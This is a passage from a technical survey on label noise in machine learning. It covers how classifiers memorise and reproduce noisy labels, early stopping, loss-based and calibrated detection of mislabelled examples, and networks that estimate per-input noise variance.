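The researchers also compared the label distributions with those of CIFAR-10H. At about 11% noise, the average total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, was 0.13 to 0.15 for CILN and 0.18 for PL-IDN. At nearly 50% noise, it was about 0.5 for CILN and 0.74 for PL-IDN. Mild weather effects and mild digital changes, such as brightness, came closest to the human labels. This is partly expected because CIFAR-10H workers saw uncorrupted images and usually agreed. Islam and colleagues caution that CIFAR-10H does not show how people would label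 severely corrupted photos, and that a different group of classifiers could make different mistakes.

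## What classifiers learn from one noisy label per example

Most training sets record one label per instance and don't mark the label of an ambiguous photo as doubtful. Large networks can reproduce every recorded label, including the wrong ones. A classifier trained to that point is called an interpolating classifier, and its predictions for new instances depend on how it came to fit the wrong labels.

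### Shared patterns before individual labels

Networks usually fit the patterns that many examples share before they fit individual wrong labels. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) measured this in multilayer perceptrons (plain, fully connected networks) after corrupting 20% to 80% of the training labels. After five epochs (passes through the training data), the networks predicted the correct label for 96% of the corrupted examples when 20% of labels were corrupted, and for 83% when 80% were. By then they reproduced at most 3% of the wrong labels. They began memorising the wrong labels around epoch 10 to 12, and memorisation was half complete around epoch 18 to 23. After 200 epochs they reproduced 96% to 98% of the wrong labels.

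Language models can follow the same sequence. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained them on arithmetic problems with some false answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By step 4,000 the models gave the correct answer (here, 5485) to nearly all of the corrupted problems, although the training data never contained those answers. They memorised the false answers only later. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) derives a similar pattern in theory and shows it on synthetic data. The share of wrong labels that the network reproduces drops to zero and then gradually rises.

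The arithmetic of cross-entropy helps explain the order. Suppose 100 similar photos of cats carry 70 "animal" labels and 30 "object" labels. The network cannot yet tell the photos apart, so it gives each one the same probability f of "animal". In a training step, each "animal" label raises the network's score for "animal" in proportion to 1 − f, and each "object" label lowers it in proportion to f. At f = 0.5, the net push is 70 × 0.5 − 30 × 0.5, or 20 upwards. The pushes balance at f = 0.7, where 70 × 0.3 = 30 × 0.7. The network then predicts "animal" for all 100 photos, and its probability matches the label distribution. To lower the loss further, it must use details that distinguish the 30 "object" photos from the rest, such as an odd background, and each detail helps with only a few of them.

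Full-batch training, which computes every step from the whole training set, can reverse the order in which networks fit correct and wrong labels. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that two-layer networks learning modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock) fitted wrong labels before correct ones in the first epochs, as did a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits. The proposed explanation is that a wrong label can push the model harder than a correct one. In the example of the 100 photos, once f reaches 0.7, each "object" label pushes with a strength of 0.7 and each "animal" label with a strength of 0.3.

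Uneven noise also blurs the order in which networks learn correct labels before wrong ones, because some mistakes are shared patterns. If 40 of 100 similar blurred photos carry the same wrong label, the network can learn part of that error from the group. On CIFAR-10N, Wei and colleagues counted a training image as memorised once the network gave some class a probability above 95%. The network memorised images with wrong human labels more readily than images with artificial wrong labels generated at the same class-to-class error rates. They attribute this to people making mistakes on misleading or ambiguous images.

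### Cats relabelled as objects

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, tested where a network makes errors when only one kind of image has noisy labels. They grouped the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two labels, animal and object, then relabelled each cat as an object with probability 30%. Cats are a tenth of the 50,000 training images, so this changed about 3% of all labels. They then trained a WideResNet, a large image network, until it reproduced every training label. On new images, the network called roughly 30% of cats objects, while its predictions for other animals were largely unaffected, even though the training labels had no separate category for cats.

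The Bayes classifier would call every cat an animal, because 70% of the labels for cats are "animal". To see how the network's errors depend on the noise rate, Nakkiran and Bansal randomly relabelled images from one CIFAR-10 class as another, at noise rates from 0% to 100%. The Bayes classifier would switch abruptly from the old class to the new one at 50%, but the share of test images that the network put in the new class rose roughly in proportion to the noise rate.

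In another experiment they used ten noise levels at once, numbering the classes from 0 to 9 and giving images in class k the label "1" with probability k/10. The trained network approximately reproduced all ten rates on the test images. Kernel methods, which predict from similarities between instances, and interpolating decision trees also reproduced structured noise in several datasets, so the effect is not limited to neural networks.

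### The feature-calibration conjecture

Nakkiran and Bansal propose a general rule for which patterns of noise a classifier will copy. Let L be a partition that assigns every instance to one of several groups, such as the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They call L distinguishable, with error ε, if a model trained on n instances labelled with their groups puts a new instance in the right group with probability at least 1 − ε. Their feature-calibration conjecture is that an interpolating classifier f of the same type, trained on n instances with their ordinary labels y, satisfies

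(L(x), f(x)) ≈_ε (L(x), y)

for every distinguishable partition L. The symbol ≈_ε means that the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most ε. In words, the mix of answers that the classifier gives to new instances in each group approximately matches the mix of labels in that group.

The classifier therefore reproduces the noise in a particular group only if it can distinguish that group from others. A multilayer perceptron has an error rate of nearly 40% on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so it cannot reliably tell cats from dogs. In Nakkiran and Bansal's tests, it did not confine the errors to cats. If a model could separate animals from objects but not one animal from another, the conjecture would predict only that it labels about 5% of all animals as objects.

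The rule also applies to labels without added noise. AlexNet, an early image network, correctly classifies only 56.5% of images in ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but it can tell dogs from other things with 98.4% accuracy. Terriers make up 22.4% of the dogs, and AlexNet calls 20.9% of dogs terriers, although it is often wrong about which dogs are terriers.

The formal bound is looser than the results. The WideResNet has an error of about 4% on the ten classes, so ε is about 0.04. A network that called every cat an animal would be at a distance of only 0.03 from the noisy labels, so it would also satisfy the conjecture. In a better test, Nakkiran and Bansal changed half the labels, reassigning 20% of each class to one other class and 30% to another. The Bayes classifier would be at a distance of 0.5 from those labels, but the network's confusion matrix was close to that of the training labels. Nakkiran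 and Bansal acknowledge that they do not know exactly which classifiers and datasets the conjecture covers.

### A proof for nearest neighbours

The copying can be proved for a simple classifier, 1-nearest-neighbour, which gives each new instance the label of the most similar training instance. It interpolates the training data because each training instance is its own nearest neighbour (assuming no exact duplicates).

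Suppose that all the photos in a collection show cats, and that annotators mislabel sharp photos at a rate of ρ_A = 0.02 and blurred photos at a rate of ρ_B = 0.4. Take a new blurred photo, and let δ be the probability that its nearest training photo is a sharp one. The images alone determine which training photo is nearest, so being nearest has no bearing on whether an annotator mislabelled that photo. If the neighbour is blurred, the copied label is wrong with probability ρ_B, and if it is sharp, with probability ρ_A. Therefore

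P(wrong answer for a blurred photo) = (1 − δ) × ρ_B + δ × ρ_A

This differs from ρ_B by δ × (ρ_B − ρ_A), which is less than δ. The same argument works for sharp photos with the two rates swapped. If 5% of neighbours come from the other group, the classifier is wrong on 38.1% of blurred photos and 3.9% of sharp ones, nearly matching the local flip rate in each group.

More data doesn't remove these errors. With more photos, the nearest neighbour is more similar and δ shrinks, but the neighbour's label is still a single draw, so the error on blurred photos approaches 40%.

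The general theorem of Nakkiran and Bansal allows flip rates to vary within a group, but it also requires the nearest neighbour of a random new instance to be distributed almost like a random instance. Otherwise a few training instances could be the nearest neighbours of much of the group, and their labels would have too much influence.

### A sampler rather than a Bayes classifier

A classifier that copies local noise rates behaves like a sampler from π(x), outputting each category about as often as annotators would choose it. A trained classifier gives a fixed answer for each photo, so the randomness comes from the training labels. If researchers repeatedly collected new labels and retrained the classifier, it would answer "cat" about 60% of the time for a photo that 60% of annotators would label "cat".

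The sampler, which draws its label at random from the annotators' distribution, makes more errors than the Bayes classifier, which always picks the most likely label. On a blurred photo that annotators split 60/40 in favor of "cat", the sampler disagrees with a new annotator 48% of the time, as often as two annotators disagree with each other. The Bayes classifier disagrees 40% of the time. On a photo split 98/2, the figures are 3.9% and 2%. If every photo really shows a cat, the sampler mislabels 40% of the blurred photos and the Bayes classifier mislabels none.

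If the target is the distribution of annotators' labels, however, sampling has an advantage. Across many photos that annotators split 60/40, the sampler's answers reproduce that split overall, while the Bayes classifier always answers "cat". A single answer still doesn't show that the photo is ambiguous.

Averaging the predictions of samplers brings the result closer to that of the Bayes classifier. A vote among the 25 nearest neighbours is wrong on about 15% of blurred photos, compared with 40% for a single neighbour, and the error approaches zero as the number of similar neighbours grows. Nakkiran and Bansal found that random forests, which combine many decision trees, and ensembles of networks also behave more like the Bayes classifier than their individual members do.

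The evidence that classifiers sample from the label distribution is stronger for groups of examples than for single ones. Nakkiran and Bansal trained 100 kernel classifiers on samples of 5,000 handwritten digits, relabelling 40% of the zeros as ones afresh each time. For each test digit, they compared the distribution of the 100 predictions with the true label distribution, and the average total variation distance was 0.036. But only about a tenth of the digits are zeros, so an ensemble that ignored the noise would also average about 0.04, despite a distance of 0.4 on each zero. The low average therefore doesn't show whether the classifiers reproduced the noise on individual zeros.

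Another test compared pairs of classifiers trained on separate data. If both classifiers act as samplers, they should agree with each other about as often as each agrees with a new label. This held on average for networks, kernels and decision trees, but not on individual images. For one kernel method, the difference between the two agreement probabilities averaged 0.008, but its typical absolute value was 0.133.

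### When networks do not copy the noise

A network reproduces label noise on test images only if it has fitted that noise in training. When Nakkiran and Bansal stopped training early, the network had not yet learned to classify 30% of cats as objects on the training images, so it did not do so on the test images either. With another set of noisy labels, the same kinds of errors appeared in the training and test sets together as training continued. Regularisation, which penalises complex solutions, had a similar effect to early stopping. With a stronger penalty, a kernel method fitted less of the noise, and its predictions moved towards those of the Bayes classifier.

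This may also explain why the standard networks trained on the worst CIFAR-10N labels had a test error of 22%, well below the 40% noise rate. Training may have stopped before the networks fit every label.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, prove that if gradient descent is stopped at a suitable time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows. They study a linear classifier with Gaussian features that outnumber the training examples. The label probability varies from instance to instance, so the noise is uneven. For a broad class of such problems, an early-stopped classifier needs only polynomially many examples to come close to the Bayes error, while any interpolating classifier needs exponentially many. The proof uses the true parameters to choose the stopping time,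 so the theorem shows what good tuning could achieve but doesn't provide a practical stopping rule.

Wu and colleagues also connect early stopping to L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, though the two methods are not interchangeable. For a wide class of smooth convex problems, early-stopped solutions can be paired with L2-regularised ones so that the ratio of their sizes is between 0.585 and 3.415 and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees.

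A newer study, *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026), found that large image networks may not need early stopping. The researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 2,800 photos of each, plus 1,400 photos of automobiles randomly labelled "cat" or "dog", which made up a fifth of the training set. They then measured errors on new photos of cats and dogs. Small and shallow networks eventually got worse as they memorised the automobile labels. Larger, deeper convolutional networks reached their best test accuracy after memorising all the automobile labels, and early stopping brought no visible benefit.

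This result fits the cat experiment, because a network that confines the noise to automobiles should still classify cats and dogs well. Its answers for new automobiles could be arbitrary without affecting the test score. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also gave random labels to some of the cats and dogs, and report the same qualitative behaviour, which is harder to reconcile with the conjecture. If 20% of those labels are random, about 10% are wrong, and a network that copied them all should become noticeably less accurate late in training.

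*Reason to Rote* provides a clearer exception, showing that fitting a wrong label exactly does not always spread the error to similar instances. By the end of training, its language models had memorised the false sums but were still almost perfectly accurate on new sums.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová describe how this can happen in a solvable model, a kernel method whose training labels either follow a linear rule or are random. With many examples and features, the matrix of similarities between training instances is approximately

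μ₁² C + μ⋆² I

plus a term that does not affect the errors. C contains the ordinary linear similarities, which let the method learn the shared rule. I is the identity matrix, which links each training instance only to itself, so the method can use this part to fit a random label without changing its predictions elsewhere. If μ⋆ is too small relative to μ₁, random labels distort the shared rule and early stopping helps. If it is too large, accuracy improves until the end of training, but the final classifier is worse than a better-balanced kernel would give. At the boundary between these cases, the fully trained classifier is the best of all the kernels and stopping times they considered. The theory does not explain how a deep network would arrive at such a balance.

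A model trained on each example about once has little opportunity to memorise individual labels. Each label is a fresh draw when the model encounters it, so each training step lowers, on average, the expected cross-entropy over all possible labels. This expected loss is smallest when the prediction equals π(x). Much language-model pretraining is close to single-pass, although a model can still memorise repeated text. Wu and colleagues cite theory for linear regression in which a single pass approaches the lowest achievable error even where interpolation may not.

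The evidence here is indirect for language models. The models in *Reason to Rote* solved the corrupted problems correctly before they memorised the false answers, so stopping training at that point would have avoided the memorisation. But these were arithmetic problems with one correct answer each, and ordinary text often has many reasonable continuations.

### Common and rare instances

The number of similar training examples also affects how much error memorising a label causes. Liu sorts instances by how often they, or near-duplicates of them, appear in the training data. An instance that appears l times has l recorded labels, each drawn separately. Liu says that a network has memorised these labels if it predicts each class as often as that class appears among them. If an instance appears three times and one of its labels is wrong, a network that has memorised them misclassifies it a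 third of the time.

The extra error from memorising an instance's labels is τ_l × (share of its labels that are wrong). The weight τ_l is the expected frequency of the instance among future cases, given that it appeared l times among n training examples:

τ_l = E[α^(l+1) (1 − α)^(n−l)] / E[α^l (1 − α)^(n−l)]

Here α is the instance's true frequency, and E is the average over possible instance frequencies. As a rough guide, an instance that appears 25 times in 50,000 examples will make up about 25 in 50,000 future cases. Memorising labels that are 40% wrong then adds about 0.02 percentage points to the overall error, 25 times as much as for an instance that appears once. Rare instances can still matter in total if there are many of them.

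Common instances are also easier to repair. Loss correction adjusts the training loss for a known flip rate, and Liu shows that this is equivalent to changing the labels. If both classes have the same flip rate ρ, and a share s of an instance's labels are correct, training with the corrected loss is like training with a correct share of

(s − ρ) / (1 − 2ρ)

limited to the range from 0 to 1. With ρ = 0.4 and 14 correct labels out of 25, s is 0.56 and the corrected share is 0.8. With only 11 correct labels, s is 0.44 and the corrected share falls to 0.2. Correction strengthens whichever label is in the majority, so it helps when most of the labels are right and does harm when most are wrong.

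The table gives the results for a flip rate of 0.4, assuming that the network memorises either the recorded labels or the corrected ones.

| Similar instances | Correction reduces the error | Correction increases the error | Average error, recorded labels | Average error, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 43% | 29% | 40% | 35% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 40% | 19% |

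With one label, correction changes nothing, because the corrected share is limited to 0 or 1 and so equals the recorded label. With three labels, exactly two are wrong 29% of the time, and correction then makes the prediction worse. With 25, it usually helps. Liu proves that for an instance with l labels and flip rate ρ, the probability of an improvement is at least 1 − exp(−2l(1/2 − ρ)²), which approaches 1 as l grows, but slowly when ρ is near one half. The flip rate may be higher for rare instances, which are harder for people to recognise, and Liu warns that such instances may come from historically disadvantaged groups.

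Label smoothing mixes each recorded label with an equal share for every class. If the smoothing share is 20% and the only label for an instance is wrong, the network gives the correct answer 10% of the time instead of never. This limits the worst case, but the network is also wrong 10% of the time when the label is right, so at a flip rate of 0.4 the average error rises from 40% to 42%. Peer loss subtracts the loss on a randomly paired instance and label, which encourages confident predictions. Liu finds that it tends to make common instances confidently right but can make rare ones confidently wrong.

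All of this assumes the hidden-label reading, in which each example has one true label. If 25 similar photos have 15 "cat" labels and 10 "dog" labels because the photos are ambiguous, a network that memorises the 60/40 split has learned the right distribution. Correcting for a flip rate of 0.4 would change the split to 100% "cat".

### Dropping examples with high loss

Many methods look for wrong labels using the order in which a model learns its training examples. *ChronoSelect* (2025) describes the small-loss hypothesis behind these methods, that examples whose loss stays low during training are probably labelled correctly. Such methods, including Co-Teaching and DivideMix, drop or relabel the examples with high losses.

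The loss measures how unexpected a label is to the network, so a correct label can have a high loss. For example, a network might accurately learn the label distributions of sharp and blurred photos but underestimate the probability of the label "cat" for photos of an unusual breed.

| Photo | Recorded label | Probability the network gives that label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, 98/2 | cat | 0.98 | 0.02 |
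| Sharp, 98/2 | dog | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| Blurred, 60/40 | cat | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Blurred, 60/40 | dog | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Unusual breed | cat | 0.30 | 1.20 |

The sharp photo of a cat mislabelled "dog" has by far the highest loss. The correctly labelled photo of the unusual breed has the next highest, followed by a blurred photo given the minority label.

In a collection with equal numbers of sharp and blurred photos and no unusual breeds, 21% of all labels are minority answers. Discarding the 21% of labels with the highest losses removes every "dog" label, and 20 in every 21 of those belong to blurred photos. Whether this improves the data depends on what the labels mean. If all the blurred photos show cats, the method removes only mistakes. If 40% of them show dogs, it removes correct labels. If the photos are ambiguous and π(x) is the target, it makes a 60/40 split look certain.

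Some genuine mistakes also go undetected because networks readily memorise human errors on misleading images, so those errors can soon have low losses. Liu plotted the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled CIFAR-10 images during training, and the two distributions overlapped under both class-conditional and instance-dependent noise.

Calibrating a model before using it to look for mislabeled examples can reduce one cause of false alarms. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) tested four detectors on 19 text and tabular datasets. The detectors used the loss, the model's confidence in the recorded label, its margin over the other labels, or the agreement among several models. The noisy labels came from simple rules, such as treating any film review that contains the word "pleasant" as positive. After training the base model, the researchers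 used separate data to adjust its probabilities to match observed frequencies. They then removed the most suspicious examples and trained a new classifier on the rest. Calibration significantly reduced this classifier's loss on clean test data for all four detectors.

The improvement appears to come partly from treating rare classes more fairly. A model trained mostly on common classes often assigns too little probability to correct labels from rare ones. If it assigns a spam probability of 0.3 to a group of messages that are spam 80% of the time, calibration raises the probability to 0.8, and the loss of a correct "spam" label falls from 1.20 to 0.22. Calibrated detectors removed examples from rare classes roughly in proportion, whereas uncalibrated ones removed too many.

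In a dataset of text messages, 90% of them legitimate, the five messages that the uncalibrated detector ranked as most suspicious were all labelled "spam", and three of those labels were correct. After calibration, the top five included two spam messages wrongly labelled as legitimate and two correctly labelled legitimate messages.

Calibrating on just dozens of examples helped, and the benefit levelled off in the hundreds. Calibration worked best with clean labels. When the calibration labels were as noisy as the training labels, the detectors did about as well as without calibration. The researchers also used clean validation data, which many projects would not have, to choose how many examples to remove.

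Chibane and colleagues used only linear classifiers and assumed one correct label per instance. They treated rare classes as a stand-in for difficult examples and did not test ambiguous ones, where calibration helps less. If 40% of annotators would label a photo "dog", a perfectly calibrated model gives "dog" a probability of 0.4. The detector therefore assigns a "dog" label the same score whether it is a careless mistake or a considered minority answer.

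## Models that estimate the noise level of each input

A standard classifier outputs only one set of class probabilities for each input. Other models have an additional output that estimates how noisy the target is for that input. This is easiest to understand for numerical targets, such as a person's age or a molecule's energy, where the noise level is a variance.

### Why noisy measurements deserve less weight

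Suppose that two instruments measure the same quantity and are both right on average, but the errors of the first have a variance of 1 and those of the second a variance of 9. The simple average of their readings has a variance of (1 + 9) / 4, or 2.5, which is worse than the first reading alone. If the first reading gets a weight of w and the second gets 1 − w, the variance is

w² × 1 + (1 − w)² × 9

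This variance is smallest at w = 0.9, where it equals 0.9. The best weights are proportional to each reading's precision, which is one divided by its variance. In a dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of reading, precision weighting is as accurate as a simple average of about 2.8 times as much data.

The gain depends on knowing which readings are noisy. Someone who confused the two instruments and gave the noisy one a weight of 0.9 would get a variance of 7.3.

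### A loss for the mean and the variance

In most datasets nobody knows the variance of each target, so the network has to estimate it. For each input x, it outputs a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The loss for a target y is minus the logarithm of the Gaussian density, leaving out a constant:

½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

The second term divides the squared error by the variance, so a large predicted variance reduces the penalty for a large error. The first term grows with the variance, which makes it costly to predict a large variance everywhere. Write r for the residual y − μ(x) and v for the predicted variance. The derivatives of the loss are

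with respect to the mean: −r / v

with respect to the variance: 1 / (2v) − r² / (2v²) = (v − r²) / (2v²)

The derivative of the loss with respect to the predicted variance v, averaged over many targets for the same input, is zero when v equals the average squared residual. This average is the noise variance if the predicted mean is correct. The derivative with respect to the mean weights each error by the precision, 1/v, so an error of a given size produces a gradient nine times as large where v is 1 as where v is 9. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, trace this approach to Nix and Weigend (1994). Some reward models for language models also predict a variance.

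However, the weights come from the network's own residuals. The average squared residual at an input is the noise variance plus the squared error of the predicted mean, so a region the network has not yet learned looks the same as a noisy one. The residuals on training data can also become too small if the network memorises the targets.

### When a badly fitted region looks noisy

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a network with the Gaussian loss on an easy problem, fitting the wave 0.4 sin(2πx) from targets whose noise had a standard deviation of only 0.01. After ten million updates, the network still had not fitted the whole wave. Training with squared error, which weights every point equally, fitted it in about 100,000 updates.

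The network first finds roughly the best straight line and raises its predicted variance to match the errors. Errors above and below the line largely cancel, so training does little to bend it. Eventually the network begins to fit one part of the wave. The predicted variance falls there, which increases the weight of those points and improves their fit further. The rest of the wave keeps its large variance and has less and less influence on training. Seitzer and colleagues calculated that this weighting was equivalent to sampling a badly fitted point with a probability of about 10⁻⁵, compared with 10⁻³ under equal sampling.

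In a rough calculation, a flat line through a full wave has an average squared error of 0.08, while a well-fitted stretch has a variance of 0.0001, so points in the well-fitted stretch get 800 times the weight. Typical errors are larger in the badly fitted stretch (0.28 compared with 0.01), but this offsets only part of the difference. A typical well-fitted point still has about 28 times as much influence on the network as a badly fitted one, whereas squared error would reverse that ratio.

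The remedy proposed by Seitzer and colleagues, called β-NLL, multiplies each point's loss by σ²ᵝ. Training treats this factor as a constant when it computes gradients, so the network cannot lower the loss by changing the factor. The pull on the mean becomes

r / σ^(2 − 2β)

With β = 0 this is the original loss, and with β = 1 the mean receives the same gradient as under squared error. With β = 0.5 the gradient for the mean is the residual divided by the standard deviation instead of the variance. If the predicted variances match the errors, every point has about the same influence on the mean.

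The researchers tested the losses on two simulated tasks that require predicting how an object will move. One task is one-dimensional, and the other involves a robot arm picking up objects. The table gives the root mean squared error on test data.

| Loss | One-dimensional task | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian loss (β = 0) | 0.0192 | 0.00163 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 0.0064 | 0.00096 |
| β-NLL, β = 1 | 0.0074 | 0.00102 |
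| Squared error | 0.0068 | 0.00103 |

On the one-dimensional task, the original loss neglected the most important points, those with non-trivial physical interactions. The Gaussian loss can neglect a region even when its targets are almost free of noise, whereas in the earlier two-region example, uneven label noise made a simple classifier neglect a region whose labels were noisy.

β-NLL is not always the best choice. Seitzer and colleagues also used 12 standard regression datasets and counted how often each loss was statistically indistinguishable from the most accurate one. The original loss managed this on 5 datasets, β-NLL with β = 0.5 on 7, and plain squared error on all 12. On those datasets, weighting points by an estimated variance brought no visible gain in accuracy, despite its theoretical advantage. Losses based on Student's t-distribution, which allows for uncertainty about the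 variance, generally gave the observed targets a higher probability than β-NLL did, but their means were usually less accurate.

### When the variance collapses

The opposite failure affects networks flexible enough to reproduce every training target. For a residual r, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance is r², where it equals log |r| + ½. Each tenfold reduction in the residual then lowers the loss by 2.3, so the loss has no lower bound. A classifier's cross-entropy, by contrast, cannot fall below zero.

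Underestimating the noise can greatly increase the loss on new data. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, but the network has fitted the training targets so closely that it predicts a standard deviation of 0.01. Squared residuals on new data average at least 1, so the expected loss is at least 4,995, compared with 0.5 for a correct mean and variance.

Jordahn and colleagues observed the collapse on UTKFace, a dataset of face photographs labelled with ages. A network trained with the Gaussian loss had a test loss of 27.4. Multiplying all its variances by one constant, chosen on held-out data, reduced this to 3.4. Across their experiments, the variances were often far too small but still larger for inputs with larger errors. On two tabular datasets, where training stopped before the network had memorised the targets, the loss was reasonable even without rescaling.

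### Sharp transitions under regularisation

Penalising large parameters is a common way to prevent memorisation. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, examined how strong the penalty should be when one network predicts the mean and another predicts the precision. They minimised

ρ × Gaussian loss + (1 − ρ) × [γ × S_mean + (1 − γ) × S_precision]

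where each S is the sum of the squared parameters of one network. The setting ρ controls how much the data matter relative to the penalties, and γ divides the penalty between the two networks.

The researchers trained networks six times at each setting in a grid, using simulated data, four standard regression datasets and data from a climate simulation. Gradual changes in ρ and γ produced abrupt changes in the fit. The predicted mean passed through nearly every target when the penalty on it was weak, but was almost flat when the penalty was strong, and the model then fitted most of the variation as noise. A fairly narrow range of settings between these extremes gave a useful mean and variance. At some settings, one run overfitted and another underfitted, although only the random starting values differed.

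To test whether these transitions were specific to neural networks, Wong-Toi and colleagues replaced both networks with smooth functions and penalised their steepness. Numerical solutions showed the same types of fit in the same order. The analysis also shows why both functions need regularisation. Without any penalty, setting the derivative for the mean to zero requires every residual to be zero, and setting the derivative for the variance to zero requires each variance to equal its squared residual. Every variance would then be zero, but a Gaussian needs a positive variance, so there is no solution. If only one function is penalised, the loss has no lower limit.

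These proofs apply to training on one fixed set of targets. If each input had many independent noisy targets, a single mean could not match them all, and the average squared residual would stay at least as large as the noise variance. Repeated labels for the same input therefore protect against the collapse.

Wong-Toi and colleagues also suggest searching only the settings with ρ = 1 − γ, which reduces a two-dimensional search to one dimension. In tests on five real datasets, the models selected this way predicted the mean more accurately than β-NLL on three and tied on one. On the fifth, a housing dataset, the selected model's mean squared error was 1.22, compared with 0.32 for β-NLL. The selected model did no better than always predicting the average, which would score about 1 because the targets were standardised. On all five datasets, the selected models' predicted standard deviations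 were closer to the absolute errors than those of β-NLL. But this measure somewhat favours standard deviations that are too small, because the average absolute error under Gaussian noise is only about 0.8 standard deviations.

### Fitting the variance afterwards

Jordahn and colleagues avoid both failures by estimating the variance only after the mean. They train the network on squared error alone, freeze it, and run it on held-out examples. Because the network has not memorised these targets, the residuals show how large its errors on new data are likely to be. For each layer, they fit a linear formula that predicts the variance from that layer's features. The final prediction is an equally weighted mixture of the resulting Gaussians, which all have the same mean.

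They use every layer because the last one may have lost information about the noise. Suppose the target's mean depends only on one input variable and its noise only on another. A network can predict the mean perfectly without passing the second variable on to its last layer. In most of the experiments, intermediate layers gave better variance estimates than the last layer, and the mixture was usually better still.

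The tests covered 13 targets, ten of them molecular properties and the others ages, house prices and years. The jointly trained networks' variances were also rescaled on the held-out data, so the collapse did not affect them. The new method had the lowest test loss on 10 of the 13 targets. For one measure of molecular energy, its loss was −3.46, compared with −2.98 for the best jointly trained network. For another, it needed only 200 held-out molecules to outperform the alternatives.

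Because the method leaves the original network unchanged, it also works on models that would take too much compute to retrain. Jordahn and colleagues applied it to UMA and AllScAIP, two chemistry models trained on 100 million molecules, using 10,000 held-out examples at a time. Using the method instead of a constant variance lowered the test loss from 0.29 to −1.36 for UMA and from −0.35 to −1.94 for AllScAIP.

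This approach gives up precision weighting, since it fits the mean to noisy and clean targets with equal weight. The loss of accuracy appears small. On 12 of the 13 targets, the average error with β-NLL was within about 5% of the error with squared error alone. On the other target, β-NLL did much better, but the results with squared error varied widely between runs.

When Jordahn and colleagues trained until the predicted mean stopped improving, they did not see the failure that Seitzer and colleagues describe. They suggest that other researchers may have stopped too early because they monitored the Gaussian loss on validation data. Stopping early could explain some poor results, but not a network's failure to fit the wave in ten million updates. The failure is real, but it may be uncommon in large networks that learn rich features quickly.

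Even a variance fitted on held-out data combines noise in the targets with the network's own mistakes. It estimates the likely size of the prediction error, which can be large even for an input that every annotator would label the same way.

### Noise on a classifier's scores

When the target is a category, the noise can act on the scores that a classifier computes for each class. Collier, Mustafa and colleagues (2021), in *Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification*, assume that the recorded label is the class with the highest noisy score:

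u_c(x) = μ_c(x) + ε_c(x)

If every ε_c is an independent draw from a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the probability that class c has the highest score is exactly

exp(μ_c) / Σ_j exp(μ_j)

This is the softmax, the formula that standard networks use to turn scores into probabilities. A standard classifier therefore corresponds to a model in which the noise is equally strong for every class and image.

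Collier and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the class scores, with a covariance matrix Σ(x) that depends on the image. With two classes, only the difference between the scores matters. Suppose that "cat" scores 1 higher than "dog" on average for both a sharp photo and a blurred one. If the noise in that difference has a standard deviation of 0.49 for the sharp photo, the model gives "cat" a probability of 98%. If the standard deviation is 3.95 for the blurred photo, the probability is only 60%.

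With many classes there is no simple formula for these probabilities, so the model estimates them by sampling. It draws S sets of noisy scores, converts each to probabilities with a softmax, and averages the results:

p_c(x) ≈ (1/S) × Σ_s softmax(u⁽ˢ⁾(x) / τ)_c

Training then applies the ordinary cross-entropy to this average.

The temperature τ is necessary because picking the highest score gives no useful gradient. A small change in the scores usually doesn't change which one is highest. The softmax is a smooth substitute that gets closer to picking the highest score as τ falls. If "cat" leads by 0.5, it gets a probability of 62% at τ = 1 and 97% at τ = 0.15. Low temperatures also make the gradients more erratic, so researchers choose τ using validation data. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* introduced an earlier version of this classifier in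 2017 and in effect used τ = 1.

The noise changes how the model learns from a surprising label. Suppose the model scores "cat" 4 points above "dog", but the recorded label is "dog". A standard softmax gives "dog" a probability of 1.8%, and the label lowers the score gap with a gradient of size 0.98. If the gap instead has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4, and the model always picks the class with the higher noisy score, "dog" has a probability of 16%. The label then lowers the gap and raises the standard deviation, each with a gradient of size 0.38. A "cat" label would raise the gap and lower the standard deviation, each with a gradient of size 0.07. The model can therefore fit some wrong labels by raising its noise estimate, with less change to its scores.

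### Making the covariance affordable

The noise may be correlated across classes. A photo of a dog can leave annotators unsure between two breeds without making "elephant" any more likely. A full covariance matrix can represent these correlations, but with K classes it has K(K + 1)/2 distinct entries for each image. That is about 500,000 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and 239 million for the 21,843 classes of ImageNet-21k.

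Collier and colleagues therefore use a low-rank approximation:

Σ(x) = V(x)V(x)ᵀ + diag(d(x)²)

Here V(x) has K rows and only R columns, and d(x) has one entry per class. To generate the noise, the model draws K random numbers that each affect one class and R that each affect many classes. With R = 15, V(x) and d(x) have 16,000 entries in total for an ImageNet photo, compared with about 500,000 distinct entries in a full covariance matrix.

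Even this method is too large for ImageNet-21k, where the layer that computes V(x) would need more than 2.2 billion parameters with R = 50. A smaller version learns one matrix V for all images and only rescales it for each image, which reduces the number to about 45 million.

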